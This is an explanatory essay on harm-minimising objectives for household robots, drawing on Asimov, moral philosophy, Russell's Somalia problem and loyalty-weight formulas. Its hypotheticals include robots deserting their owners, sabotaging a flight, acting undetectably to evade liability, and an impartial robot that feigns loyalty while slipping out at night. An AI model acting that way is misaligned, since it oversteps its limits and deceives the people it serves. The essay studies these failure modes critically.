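# Open-ended harm minimisation and limited objectives for household robots

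## What does it mean to tell a robot to minimise harm?

A household robot does domestic work, such as washing up or cleaning, and chooses at least some of its own actions. To choose, it needs an objective, which is a quantity or rule for ranking its possible actions. The objective "minimise harm" sets no limit on which harms count. On its widest reading, called open-ended harm minimisation, the robot counts all harm to anyone, anywhere, whether or not it causes that harm. Such a robot has reason to leave its chores, search an enormous range of possible actions, and treat its owner's instructions as minor. Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. One penalises the robot's own impact on the world, and the other limits the goal or responsibility that the designer gives it.

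### One kitchen, three instructions

Suppose a robot is washing up after dinner when a guest reaches for a pan that is still hot. In another country, a stranger is in danger of starving, and the robot could help, if only by raising money or alerting someone nearby.

The robot's candidate action set is the collection of actions or plans it compares before choosing one: rinse the next plate, call out a warning, catch the guest's arm, contact an aid agency, walk out of the house, or stand still. The baseline is the state of the world that a designer compares with the actual state to measure harm or impact. One natural baseline here is what would have happened if the robot had stood still, in which case the guest would have burned a hand. Another is the state of the kitchen a moment ago, when the hand was unhurt. The same action can count as harmful under one of these baselines and harmless under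 the other.

The instruction "minimise harm" doesn't specify its scope, meaning whose harm counts, where, over what period, and how the robot may act. A designer could set these limits by counting only harm to people in the house, looking only an hour ahead, and letting the robot speak to guests but not grab them.

Three instructions that sound alike have different meanings when written as formulas. In these formulas, A is the set of candidate actions, hᵢ(a) is the expected harm to person i if the robot takes action a, and ∅ is the action of standing still.

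- **Minimise all harm:** choose the a in A with the smallest Σᵢ hᵢ(a), where the sum runs over everybody.
- **Do not cause harm:** choose only among actions for which hᵢ(a) ≤ hᵢ(∅) for every person i, and within that group do the chores as well as possible.
- **Minimise your own impact:** choose the a with the smallest d(s(a), s(∅)), where s(a) is the state of the world after a, and d measures how far apart two states are, whether the difference is good or bad.

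| Instruction | The guest and the pan | The stranger far away | The washing-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise all harm | Stop the guest, unless something worse needs attention first | Help, by whatever means work best | Drop it whenever another action prevents more harm |
| Do not cause harm | May warn the guest, need not | May help, need not | Carry on, without hurting anyone |
| Minimise your own impact | Keep out of it: an unburned hand is also a change | Keep out of it | Leave the dishes dirty, unless the designer adds a task to the objective |

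Standing still gets a perfect score of zero on "minimise your own impact", which is why that instruction is useless without a task beside it. Standing still also passes the "do not cause harm" test automatically, because hᵢ(∅) cannot exceed itself. Under "minimise all harm" it has no such privilege. It is one more action with a score, and usually a bad one, given how much preventable suffering there is. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell has his imaginary household robot leave for Somalia on these grounds.)

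The sum also permits trades that the person-by-person test rules out. If breaking one guest's arm would save two others from broken arms, the total falls, so by this measure the robot should do it. "Do not cause harm" rules out the action because the first guest ends up worse off than if the robot had stood still.

### Asimov's Laws and the inaction clause

Most people who know the idea of a harm-avoiding robot first met it through the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. He started writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its creator and wanted robots built by engineers, according to a quotation from him in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993). Asimov credited his Laws of Robotics to his editor, John W. Campbell, and a conversation they had in December 1940. Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in Asimov's stories, according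 to the SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*.

In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) has a character recite the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to hurt people, and also to let them come to harm "through inaction". The Second Law tells it to do what people order, unless that would mean breaking the First Law. The Third Law has it look after itself, so long as this doesn't get in the way of the other two.

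Asimov added the second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, in "Runaround" in March 1942. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics* records the earlier wording from "Liar!", a story of May 1941, which was only a ban, "On no conditions is a human being to be injured in any way". Asimov later wrote in his autobiography that he added the clause because of "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough with the lines "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive". A robot with only the ban could watch a man drown without breaking any rule, and so would be the kind of moral agent Clough was mocking.

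"Runaround" also illustrates the clause. A man named Powell deliberately walks into Mercury's lethal sunlight, hoping a malfunctioning robot will come to save him. An older robot, which is not supposed to move without a rider, sets off towards him instead. Powell shouts "I order you to stop!" but it keeps coming, because he is in danger and the First Law outranks his order.

The added clause changes what a robot must do to comply. A robot can always obey a ban on harming anyone by standing still, but the clause requires it to keep acting as long as any human being anywhere faces a harm it could prevent. The wording leaves open which human beings the robot must protect, how likely or how soon the harm must be, and how much of its other work the robot should give up. In Asimov's stories the duty mostly stays manageable because the robots respond to dangers in front of them. However, that limit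 depends on the robots' information and reach, both of which are much greater for a robot with a network connection.

Asimov saw problems both with requiring robots to prevent harm and with removing that requirement. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people work near radiation in doses that are safe for them but ruin robots' brains. The robots keep rushing in to rescue people who are not in danger, and destroy themselves. The operators therefore obtain some robots that are forbidden to harm people but not required to protect them. Such a robot would be free to drop a heavy weight above someone if it knew it could catch the weight in time, and could then decide not to catch it.

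He later widened the duty further with the Zeroth Law, which he stated in 1985 and placed above the others. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or to let humanity come to harm by inaction. The SF Encyclopedia traces the idea to a 1950 story in which vast stationary machines do small harms to individuals for the good of the whole. This replaces a test on each person with a sum over everybody. In the novel *Foundation and Earth*, a robot admits that it could never apply the law in practice, because injury to a person can be estimated but "Humanity is an abstraction".

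A recent attempt to put the First Law into mathematics runs into the same gaps. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) sketch a robot that estimates how well each person is doing and acts to make low harm more likely than high harm. They could not write the law down without choosing its scope, both whom it covers and how far ahead the robot plans. Their version covers "the humans in the environment", so whom it protects depends on where the environment ends. By default, the robot takes its planning horizon from the people it protects. If there are several, Da Costa and colleagues expect the horizon to match that of the most far-sighted person. They offer this as an illustration and call the question of how to combine different people's harms a complex ethical and societal one, which seems right.

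### Doing harm and allowing it

The inaction clause puts harm that a robot does and harm that it allows under one rule. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether the two should be treated alike. In both cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, someone could have prevented a bad outcome and did not. The dispute is over whether it matters how that person was connected to the outcome.

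Philippa Foot distinguished four ways an agent can be connected to a harm. The robot *initiates* harm if it presses the hot pan into the guest's hand. It *sustains* harm if it turns the hob back on while the pan is cooling. It *enables* harm if it removes a guard between the guest and the pan, and it *forbears to prevent* harm if it sees the guest reach for the pan and does nothing. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and the other two as allowing it. Philosophers disagree about enabling. Some treat every removal of a barrier as doing harm, and others say it depends on the case, for instance on who put the barrier there.

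Foot thought the difference mattered because people have both rights against interference and rights to aid, and it normally takes more to justify overriding a right against interference. Warren Quinn added that if anyone may injure me whenever others would gain more than I lose, then my body is not really mine and belongs to the community to use as it sees best.

James Rachels gave the classic argument on the other side. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to drown his, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Most people struggle to see any moral difference between the two men, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn answered that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns what it takes to justify each, so an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to save can still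 be equally wicked, as they are with Smith and Jones. This is a good answer to Rachels, but some cases of allowing harm are still as serious as anything a person could do, such as parents not feeding their children. Roles create duties to prevent harm, and a household robot might likewise have a sphere of responsibility, the set of harms that a robot in its role must avoid, prevent or report.

The formula for "do not cause harm" captures the distinction only roughly, and it has known failures. It compares what happens with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. In Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample, an SS officer tortures someone to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same. The victim would have died anyway, so by this comparison the officer did no harm, yet he plainly killed the victim. The same problem could arise with two robots in one kitchen, where neither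 would count as causing a harm that the other would have caused anyway.

Whether a robot causes harm or merely allows it can also depend on when the baseline starts. Suppose the robot put the hot pan on the table ten minutes ago and now fails to warn someone who is about to be burned. It merely allows the burn if the baseline starts now, but causes it if the baseline starts before the washing-up. Asimov's falling weight has the same structure, as does the case of a poisoner who has already poisoned the teapot but can still warn the victim. Jason Hanna argues that failing to warn is neither quite like killing nor quite like ordinary letting die. The poisoner should warn her one victim rather than save five strangers from drowning, but she may not run over an innocent person to get there in time. A designer who wants the robot to deal with its own hazards first has to specify that.

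A strict ban could also stop the robot from moving at all. Clarke observes that in Asimov's stories a robot often cannot act without some risk to a human. In the first of them, the robot Robbie snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue more generally that if doing harm is especially hard to justify, we should be as passive as possible, because everything we do may have harmful effects in the distant future that nobody can foresee. Equally likely unforeseeable benefits would not solve the problem because, on their view as reported in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025), doing good lacks the special moral weight that doing harm has.

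Charlotte Unruh's reply depends on risk as one can judge it beforehand, and so does the formula above. Because hᵢ(a) is *expected* harm, a remote effect that is as likely to spare person i an injury as to cause one cancels out before the test applies. If the designer instead applied the test to each possible future separately and then added up the failures, nothing would cancel, and the robot would be unable to act.

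Frances Kamm thinks some of this carries over to machines. Reasons that rest on the standing of the victim apply whoever or whatever does the harm, whereas reasons that rest on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. The case for the inaction clause is weaker than this might suggest, because although a robot has no life of its own for endless rescue work to take over, its owner does. Fiona Woollard argues that people need permission to allow harm if their bodies and their other belongings are to be truly theirs. A robot is a belonging, so on her argument a duty to send it to help strangers would fall on the owner, and would need the same kind of justification as any other claim on the owner's property.

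### Is penalising harm the same as rewarding help?

A designer might hope to avoid the dispute by giving the robot a large penalty for harming people and no reward for helping them. A reader's comment under *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, says there is no difference, because a negative weight on harming others is just a big positive weight on helping them. Another comment replies that one can treat gains and losses relative to the status quo differently. Both comments are right, but they describe different formulas, and only the second formula uses the status quo as a baseline.

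Let wᵢ(a) be how well person i fares if the robot takes action a. If harm is the negative of w, then minimising total harm and maximising total well-being rank every action identically, and the first comment is correct. Da Costa and colleagues define harm this way, and they note that the result may be stronger than the First Law, since the robot could go beyond preventing harm in the everyday sense. Subtracting a baseline wᵢ(∅) does not change the ranking, because the baseline is the same number whichever action the robot picks.

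The two come apart once losses and gains have different weights. Let Δᵢ = wᵢ(a) − wᵢ(∅), and score each action by

Σᵢ [ g · max(0, Δᵢ) − l · max(0, −Δᵢ) ],

where g is the weight on making people better off than the baseline and l the weight on making them worse off. Suppose that the robot can save the guest from a burn worth 5 units only by shoving a second guest aside, which costs her 3. With g = l = 1 the score is +2 and the robot shoves. With l = 2 it is 5 − 6 = −1, and the robot does not. So the second comment is right that the asymmetry makes a real difference.

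Weighting losses more heavily than gains does not keep the robot at the sink, however. Suppose g, the weight on gains, is only 0.1, and the robot can bring a distant stranger 1,000 units of benefit without making anyone worse off. That action scores 100, so if a clean kitchen is worth 1, the robot leaves. The heavier weight on losses makes it more careful not to harm anyone as it goes, but only setting g to 0 or limiting the scope of its objective removes its reason to leave.

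The robot's behaviour also depends on what counts as the status quo. According to the second comment, humans understand the concept, so a human-level AI could too. That is probably right, but people who understand it still shift their baseline with the wording of a question. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The safe plan was chosen by 72% when it was described as "200 people will be saved", and by 22% when the same outcome was described as "400 people will die". In the kitchen, if the baseline is a burned hand, stopping the guest is a gain, and with g = 0 the robot may ignore it. If the baseline is the unhurt hand of a moment ago, the burn is a loss and a robot that stands by receives the full penalty, which in effect restores the inaction clause.

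Kamm holds that the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where several causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome. She also denies that the moral difference between doing and allowing is just the difference between losses and missed gains. In her example, a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes arrives, and can get there in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. All six stand to lose their lives, yet it still seems wrong to drive on.

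### Popper's proposal and Smart's reply

Another way to break the symmetry is to count suffering and leave happiness out. Karl Popper proposed something like this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number, he suggested aiming at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He argued, in a passage reproduced on the web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal for help", and that nothing comparable obliges us to make a contented man happier. He also thought that negative demands made ethics clearer.

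In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart answered the principle of minimising suffering with the example of a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering, and under the principle the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart added that the method need not be painless, since the toothache and illness ahead of most people outweigh a brief stab in the back.

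R. N. Smart conceded that Popper had two further principles, roughly "tolerate the tolerant" and "no tyranny", which the ruler would presumably violate. But he thought they could not save the proposal, because anyone who took reducing suffering seriously enough would override them. His brother J. J. C. Smart, in a later essay also titled *Negative utilitarianism*, thought it uncharitable to read Popper as holding the view at all. J. J. C. Smart may well be right, but a robot whose only objective is to minimise suffering has no other principles, so the objection applies to it better than to Popper.

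The obvious repair, counting death as a harm, still leaves an early end with the lowest total across everybody, because everyone alive today dies once in either case and each person born later adds another death. Counting the good years that people lose by dying early gives a substantial reason against the weapon, but it also brings back the happiness that the proposal left out, and the harms of all future generations still weigh in the weapon's favour. The repair makes more difference to the rule "Do not cause harm". With suffering as the only measure, that rule would also let the ruler go ahead, since each victim suffers less than if the ruler had done nothing. Once an early death counts as a harm to the person who dies, the rule forbids the weapon, however much suffering the future holds.

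## Would the robot still do the housework?

Usually not, if it counts everybody's harm equally and can help people far away.

### Robbie leaves for Somalia

In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell (2019) imagines a woman, Harriet, who has worked out how a machine should weigh the interests of many people. Robots worldwide now run altruistic and egalitarian algorithms. Harriet comes home hungry after a long day without lunch and asks her own robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie replies that there are "humans in Somalia in more urgent need of help" and that it is leaving now, so she will have to make her own dinner.

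Harriet may be quite proud of Robbie, Russell writes, but she can't help wondering why she spent a small fortune on a robot whose first significant act is to disappear. He calls this the Somalia problem. (In a talk covered by Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, the robot abandons the family for Sudan.)

Robbie isn't malfunctioning. Its departure follows from four assumptions:

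1. A harm to Harriet counts exactly as much as an equal harm to anyone else.
2. Robbie can prevent harm a long way from home.
3. Robbie has no life, projects or rights of its own that would excuse it from doing whatever prevents the most harm.
4. However much Robbie does, someone within its reach still needs help more than Harriet needs dinner.

Given all of these, cooking is never the best use of Robbie's time. If need elsewhere eventually ran out, Robbie would come back after one long trip. Because the need doesn't run out, Harriet has in effect lost her robot for good.

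The conclusion depends on how much Harriet needs Robbie. If she were bedridden and relied on Robbie to bring her insulin, leaving might harm her as much as it would help a stranger. A robot that gave everyone equal weight could then stay, unless it could save two strangers by leaving.

Equal weighting is the easiest of the four to give up. Russell discusses the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that an agent acting on behalf of a group must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities, where a person's utility measures how far things go the way that person prefers. The main condition is that if every member is indifferent between two outcomes, the agent must be indifferent too. The proof also implicitly assumes that everybody starts with the same beliefs about the world. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that an "impersonal" agent should make them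 equal, and he meant this as a guide for public decisions, since he didn't expect private individuals to be so selfless. A household robot seems more like a private employee than a government, so a designer could accept the whole theorem and still give Harriet more weight.

### How much can morality demand of a robot?

Philosophers have argued for decades about the human version of Robbie's reasoning. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), written while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter, argues that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. By this principle, someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. The principle applies whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, and even if a million other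 people could help just as easily.

Singer accepted that, as the world stands, his argument means we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, with allowances for factors such as exhaustion, which makes people less able to help. He took this as a criticism of our ordinary standards, not of his argument. More than thirty years later, Singer (2004) reported in *Outsiders* that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed his claim about distance as such. Robbie does roughly what Singer asks of people, except that it sacrifices Harriet's dinner rather than something of its own.

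Bernard Williams objected to the idea of responsibility behind such demands, which he called negative responsibility in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). If only states of affairs matter, then I am just as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I bring about. The inaction clause in Asimov's First Law builds a version of this idea into a robot. In one of Williams's examples, a friend offers George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, a job researching chemical and biological warfare, which George hates. If he refuses, a keener rival will take the job and a push the research along faster, so a utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people bear for their own actions and reduced George to "a locus of causal intervention in the world".

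Williams also complained that utilitarianism alienates a man from the projects he has built his life around, by making him a mere "channel" between everyone's projects and the best decision. That is a serious complaint for a person, but a household robot's job is close to being such a channel.

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1994) pointed out that almost any moral view will require people to drop their projects if things get bad enough elsewhere, so the complaint against utilitarianism has to be more specific. He argued that utilitarianism requires people to give their projects attention in strict proportion to the good this does from an impersonal standpoint, although people don't come to care about things in that way. He therefore proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which permits each person to give their own projects more attention than an impersonal ranking would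 allow.

Not everyone thinks that people are entitled to such a limit. Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, observed that most moral philosophers grant this permission without defending it, and that an intuition in its favour is not a reason for it. He examined three attempts to justify it, including Scheffler's, and judged each inadequate. The essay *Care and demandingness*, from the blog Hands and Cities, adds that we don't doubt any other kind of claim because accepting it would be demanding. For example, nobody thinks a diagnosis is less likely to be true because the treatment would be gruelling.

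Russell thinks a robot can't claim the exemption, whoever is right about people. He says that humans, unlike machines, have individual rights that may conflict with a supposed obligation to act on behalf of others. He adds that we don't expect a typical person to die to save someone else, but we will certainly require robots to sacrifice their existence to save human lives. The philosopher Christopher Grau reaches a similar view. *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* (Grau, 2010) argues that whether a robot has commitments that could conflict with impartial morality is largely up to whoever builds it. A robot built without such commitments can't be alienated from them. Grau adds that it might well be immoral to give a robot such commitments and then make it set them aside.

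That may not hold for every machine. *Artificial Persons* (2026) defends the idea that an AI able to specify and revise its own sense of its good can have a good, and calls it overbearing to deny this because of contested claims about the AI's inner life. Suppose that is right, and that Robbie has a project of its own, such as learning the piano. Scheffler's prerogative would then let Robbie practise instead of going to Somalia. But practising wouldn't get dinner cooked, and Robbie could still go, because Scheffler holds that doing what produces the best outcome is always permissible. Harriet needs a robot that has to stay and do the housework, but the prerogative only permits Robbie to pursue its own projects.

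A better argument for letting Harriet keep her dinner is that she is the one who would lose it. Kagan distinguishes two complaints that people often confuse. The first is that a theory demands too much of the person acting, and the second is that it permits too much, by letting that person impose sacrifices on some people for the sake of others. Only the first arises if Harriet gives away her own dinner, but if Robbie gives it away, the second applies because Robbie is imposing the loss on her, whether or not Robbie has a self. Grau makes the same distinction. He thinks designers can avoid the objections made on the robot's behalf, but not those made on behalf of the people it affects, and he concludes that robots shouldn't treat humans in a utilitarian way.

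It is less clear how much this helps Harriet. Grau's example is a doctor who kills one healthy person and uses the organs to save five. Missing a dinner is far less serious, since Harriet can make herself a sandwich, but she has also permanently lost an expensive possession without being asked. The assumption that Robbie has no exemption of its own is probably true of any robot that a designer would want to put in a kitchen. The four assumptions leave out the possibility that Harriet might have a claim on Robbie that is worth more than one dinner.

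### The loyal robot

The simplest way to honour that claim is to have Robbie pay attention only to Harriet's preferences. Russell tries this design too, and it fails in the opposite way. Robbie reminds Harriet about dinner at seven for her twentieth wedding anniversary. She is due to meet the secretary-general at seven thirty, because she overrode Robbie's warning about the clash. Robbie tells her it has already arranged for a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. The secretary-general sends her apologies and can do lunch the next day.

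If Harriet is scrupulous, a robot that serves her preferences would never do this. If she doesn't care about other people, Robbie has no reason to hold back, and it might also steal from online bank accounts to make her richer. Some people have proposed strict liability, under which Harriet would pay for any harm Robbie does, as a dog's owner does in most US states when the dog bites a child. Russell replies that this would just ensure that Robbie acts undetectably. Even if Robbie committed no crimes, it would cut in line at the supermarket, and if a passer-by had a heart attack on the way home, it would keep walking so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt.

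In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks Russell is too quick to rule out loyal machines. To Hanson, Russell seems to imagine that only Harriet has an advanced robot, Robbie. If nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so Robbie will not easily steal, jump queues or exploit loopholes. Hanson concludes that smart robot servants would then cause no more social cheating than smart human servants do.

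This seems right about theft and queue-jumping, which have victims whose own robots would object. It works less well for the heart attack. Where the law doesn't require anyone to stop, Robbie breaks no rule by walking on, and the other loyal robots in the street have errands to run for their own owners. The robots could set up a mutual-aid scheme in which each stops to help the others' owners so that they will do the same for its own. Harriet would probably be better off with this scheme, so a loyal Robbie would join. However, it would cover only people with a robot to offer in return, which leaves out the stranger in Somalia and any passer-by who can't afford one.

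### Can one loyalty weight solve both problems?

Russell's answer to the Somalia problem is a compromise in which Robbie has some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid. In the simplest version, the robot counts its owner's interests w times as much as a stranger's, where w is a loyalty weight. At w = 1 it treats everyone equally. As w rises, it behaves more like the robot that delayed the plane.

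Let d be the harm to Harriet of a missed dinner and r the harm that Robbie could avert far away. Robbie stays home if

w·d ≥ r.

Now let p be the harm to the passer-by if nobody stops, and c the cost to Harriet if Robbie does. Robbie stops if

p > w·c.

A weight that gives the right result in both cases must therefore satisfy r/d ≤ w < p/c. Such a weight exists only if r/d < p/c, which means that stopping for the passer-by does more good per unit of loss to Harriet than going to Somalia would.

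Sometimes no loyalty weight w can both keep Robbie at home and make Robbie stop. Suppose a life is at stake in both places, so that r = p, and stopping would be at least as bad for Harriet as a missed dinner, so that c ≥ d. Keeping Robbie at home requires w·d to be at least p, and making Robbie stop requires w·c to be less than p. Since c ≥ d, w·d would then also be less than p, which contradicts the first requirement.

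In Russell's example, stopping only lets some ice cream melt, and a suitable weight does exist for that case. The table uses invented numbers, with a missed dinner counted as 1 unit of harm and a death as 1,000. Delaying the plane would spare Harriet half a unit of trouble, but each of the 200 people on board would lose 2 units.

| Robbie's choice | Harm to others | Cost to Harriet | w = 1 | w = 1,000 | w = 20,000 |
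| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Somalia, or cook | 1,000 if it cooks | 1 if it goes | Goes | Cooks | Cooks |
| Stop for the heart attack, or save the ice cream | 1,000 if it walks on | 0.1 if it stops | Stops | Stops | Walks on |
| Stop for the heart attack, or get home in time to cook | 1,000 if it walks on | 1 if it stops | Stops | Walks on | Walks on |
| Delay the plane, or leave it alone | 400 if it delays it | 0.5 if it does not | Leaves it alone | Delays it | Delays it |

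Robbie needs a weight of at least 1,000 to stay home, but it delays the plane at any weight above 800. This illustrates Hanson's other objection. He pointed out that Russell doesn't seem to notice that any extra weight on Harriet could also lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her.

Different numbers would change these thresholds, and nobody knows the right ones. Even putting a dinner and a death on one scale requires comparing different people's utilities, which economists and philosophers have argued about for at least 150 years. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) still listed how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person as an open research problem. But changing the length of the trip doesn't help, because if Robbie goes for a year instead of an evening, d and r both grow, and w only has to exceed their ratio.

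A designer could combine the loyalty weight with a ban on causing harm. The ban would protect the plane's passengers at any value of w, because Robbie's action would leave them worse off than if Robbie had done nothing. It would not protect the man with the heart attack, because Robbie only fails to help him.

*A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (Mulgan, 1997) objects to Scheffler's prerogative and proposes a version in which the strength of a reason is not simply proportional to the values and costs involved. A robot could likewise use a loyalty weight that changes with the size of the stakes, which might stop it from inconveniencing 200 people over something trivial. But when r = p and c = d, going to Somalia and stopping in the street involve the same two numbers, a cost to Harriet and a benefit to someone else. Any formula that uses only those two numbers, however complicated, gives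 the same answer in both cases. To tell them apart, Robbie needs some further fact, such as who else could help or whether it has a special duty to people nearby. Singer argues that distance in itself isn't the right kind of fact.

Harriet's own kindness doesn't solve the problem either. Russell suggests modelling a person's overall utility as their own well-being plus a caring factor times somebody else's well-being. If Harriet's caring factor for strangers is k, a Robbie that serves only her overall utility counts harm to a stranger as k times the same harm to her, which is equivalent to having a loyalty weight of 1/k. If she cares about a stranger a hundredth as much as about herself, this perfectly loyal Robbie doesn't interfere with the plane, but it still goes to Somalia, because a hundredth of 1,000 is more than one dinner.

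Harriet might reply that she obviously doesn't want that. A Robbie that learned her caring factor from her behaviour might agree, since she has presumably passed up many chances to help strangers when it would have meant giving up a dinner. It would then infer that k is below 1/1,000 and treat delaying planes for her as acceptable.

### Would anything else keep it at home?

Russell thinks it quite likely that robots would coordinate to avoid all going to Somalia, and Robbie might then be able to stay with Harriet. Singer dealt with the same worry about human donors. If everyone gave as much as possible to the refugees, the refugees would receive more than they could use, and some of the sacrifice would be pointless. He answered that this happens only when people don't know what others are giving. Those who give later can see how much is still needed, and have no obligation to give more than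 that. Networked robots could coordinate in this way much better than people can.

However, coordination only prevents too much help from going to one place. Singer reported that the refugees had received a total of about £65 million, while keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million. If Somalia already had enough robots, Robbie would go wherever another robot would do the most good, and would stay home only once nobody within reach needed it more than Harriet did. Well-coordinated robots would also start by leaving the owners who could best spare them. Harriet is healthy and can cook, so she would be among the first to lose hers. She might get it back if there were a very large number of robots and much less suffering. This isn't absurd, since Russell has billions of altruistic machines in mind, but it wouldn't help the first people who buy one.

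Russell also suggests that if society wants Robbie to help other people, it may have to compensate Harriet for its claim on Robbie's services. This is a good answer to the complaint that Robbie imposes a loss on her. A large enough payment leaves her no worse off, and she can spend it on a restaurant meal. But Robbie is then an aid worker that she owns, and she still doesn't have a household robot. It would be simpler for society to buy its own robots for relief work and let Harriet keep hers. An egalitarian Robbie might also object to the compensation, because the money would do more good in Somalia.

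Russell says that in practice no one would buy such a robot, so no one would build one and humanity would get no benefit. This is a convincing prediction about household buyers, although an aid agency might want one. But it doesn't show that Robbie's reasoning is mistaken. If anything, the prediction relies on that reasoning, since people would refuse to buy the robot because they expected it to leave.

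It does give a utilitarian designer a reason to build a partly loyal robot instead, because one that people buy, and that sometimes helps a stranger, does more good than an impartial one that nobody buys. Russell allows for this when he says that a finite machine may get better consequences by following moral rules than by calculating the best action from scratch. But the designer would have to build in the loyalty rather than leave Robbie to work it out. An impartial Robbie that understood the market might cook dinner to protect future sales, then slip out at night to do something more useful. It would act loyal only as long as sales mattered and Harriet was likely to notice.

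The remaining reply is that Robbie does the most good at home anyway. Scheffler finds two versions of this argument in earlier utilitarians. The first is that people know more about their own needs, and those of people close to them, and have more opportunities to meet them. Henry Sidgwick argued something similar, and John Stuart Mill thought that, except for one in a thousand, people rarely have the power to be public benefactors. The second is that human beings can't function well unless they look after themselves first, which hardly applies to a robot beyond charging and repairs.

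The argument from knowledge and opportunity is stronger. Robbie knows where Harriet keeps the pans, but it may be useless in a famine. Singer accepted that being better able to judge and meet the needs of people nearby would be a reason to help them first, but he thought that fast communication, fast transport and expert relief workers on the spot had mostly removed that reason. He later added that distance can make it less certain that help will arrive and do any good. If dinner is worth d, saving a life is worth r, and help succeeds with probability q, an impartial Robbie stays home when d ≥ q·r. If dinner is worth 1 and a life is worth 1,000, help would have to fail at least 99.9% of the time for Robbie to stay home.

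A kitchen robot that set off for Somalia might well fail that often, but it could help in other ways. Robbie could cook for a neighbour who pays well and send the wages to an aid agency. It would still be doing the local work it does best, but Harriet, its owner, would get her dinner only if she outbid the neighbour.

Even if working in Harriet's kitchen did do the most good today, it might not tomorrow. Scheffler distinguishes a real permission to favour one's own concerns from the finding that favouring them happens to do the most good. If Robbie stays home only because of such a finding, it has to keep comparing the washing-up with everything else it could be doing, and it leaves as soon as something else would do more good.

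## How many actions would it have to consider?

A robot that keeps comparing the washing-up with everything else it could be doing has to search through all those alternatives. How long this takes depends mostly on n, the number of actions available at each step, and k, the number of steps in a plan. If any action can follow any other, there are nᵏ plans to compare.

### Six hundred actions, five steps

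Suppose the robot can do 20 things with an object, such as lifting, rinsing or wiping it, and the kitchen holds 30 objects. That makes 600 possible actions per step and 600⁵, or about 7.8 × 10¹³, plans of five steps. At a million plans a second, the robot would need about two and a half years to simulate them all. If only 12 of the actions matter for the dishes, there are 12⁵ = 248,832 plans, which it could simulate in about a quarter of a second.

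A household robot could have to consider far more than six hundred actions. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot planner in VirtualHome, a simulated home with a few dozen types of action. Some of these involve two objects, such as putting a mug on a table. In a flat with 300 objects, putting one object on another alone accounts for nearly 90,000 possible actions.

A sensible planner wouldn't check every plan separately, because many differ only in the order of their steps. But even if order never mattered, the number of plans would fall only by a factor of about 120, cutting the time to check them from two and a half years to about a week. Even a computer a million times faster, which would finish the five-step plans in 78 seconds, would need 13 hours for six-step plans and most of a year for seven-step plans.

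Removing the limits on scope makes the search longer in four ways. Each extra person adds actions, because the robot could warn, feed or restrain them, and lengthens each simulation, which has to track what happens to them. More places bring more objects. A longer horizon adds steps, and with 600 actions a sixth step lengthens the search from two and a half years to nearly 1,500. Letting the robot phone people, buy things or persuade someone else to act also adds actions. Even if each call counts as one action, whatever the robot says, being able to ring any of 1,000 numbers raises n from 600 to 1,600, and the five-step search then takes over 330 years.

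### A robot that simulates every option

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that really does simulate every action on its list. It has what they call a consequence engine, a simulator that runs alongside the robot's normal controller and can overrule it. They used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One carried the engine, another stood in for a human, and a square on the floor served as a hole. Every half second, the engine goes through these steps:

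1. It takes the current position and heading of the robot and the "human".
2. For each action open to the robot, it simulates the next ten seconds for both of them.
3. It scores the outcome for each: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision, 10 for falling into the hole.
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves the human least unsafe, even at some risk to itself.

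Their worked example has four actions.

| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

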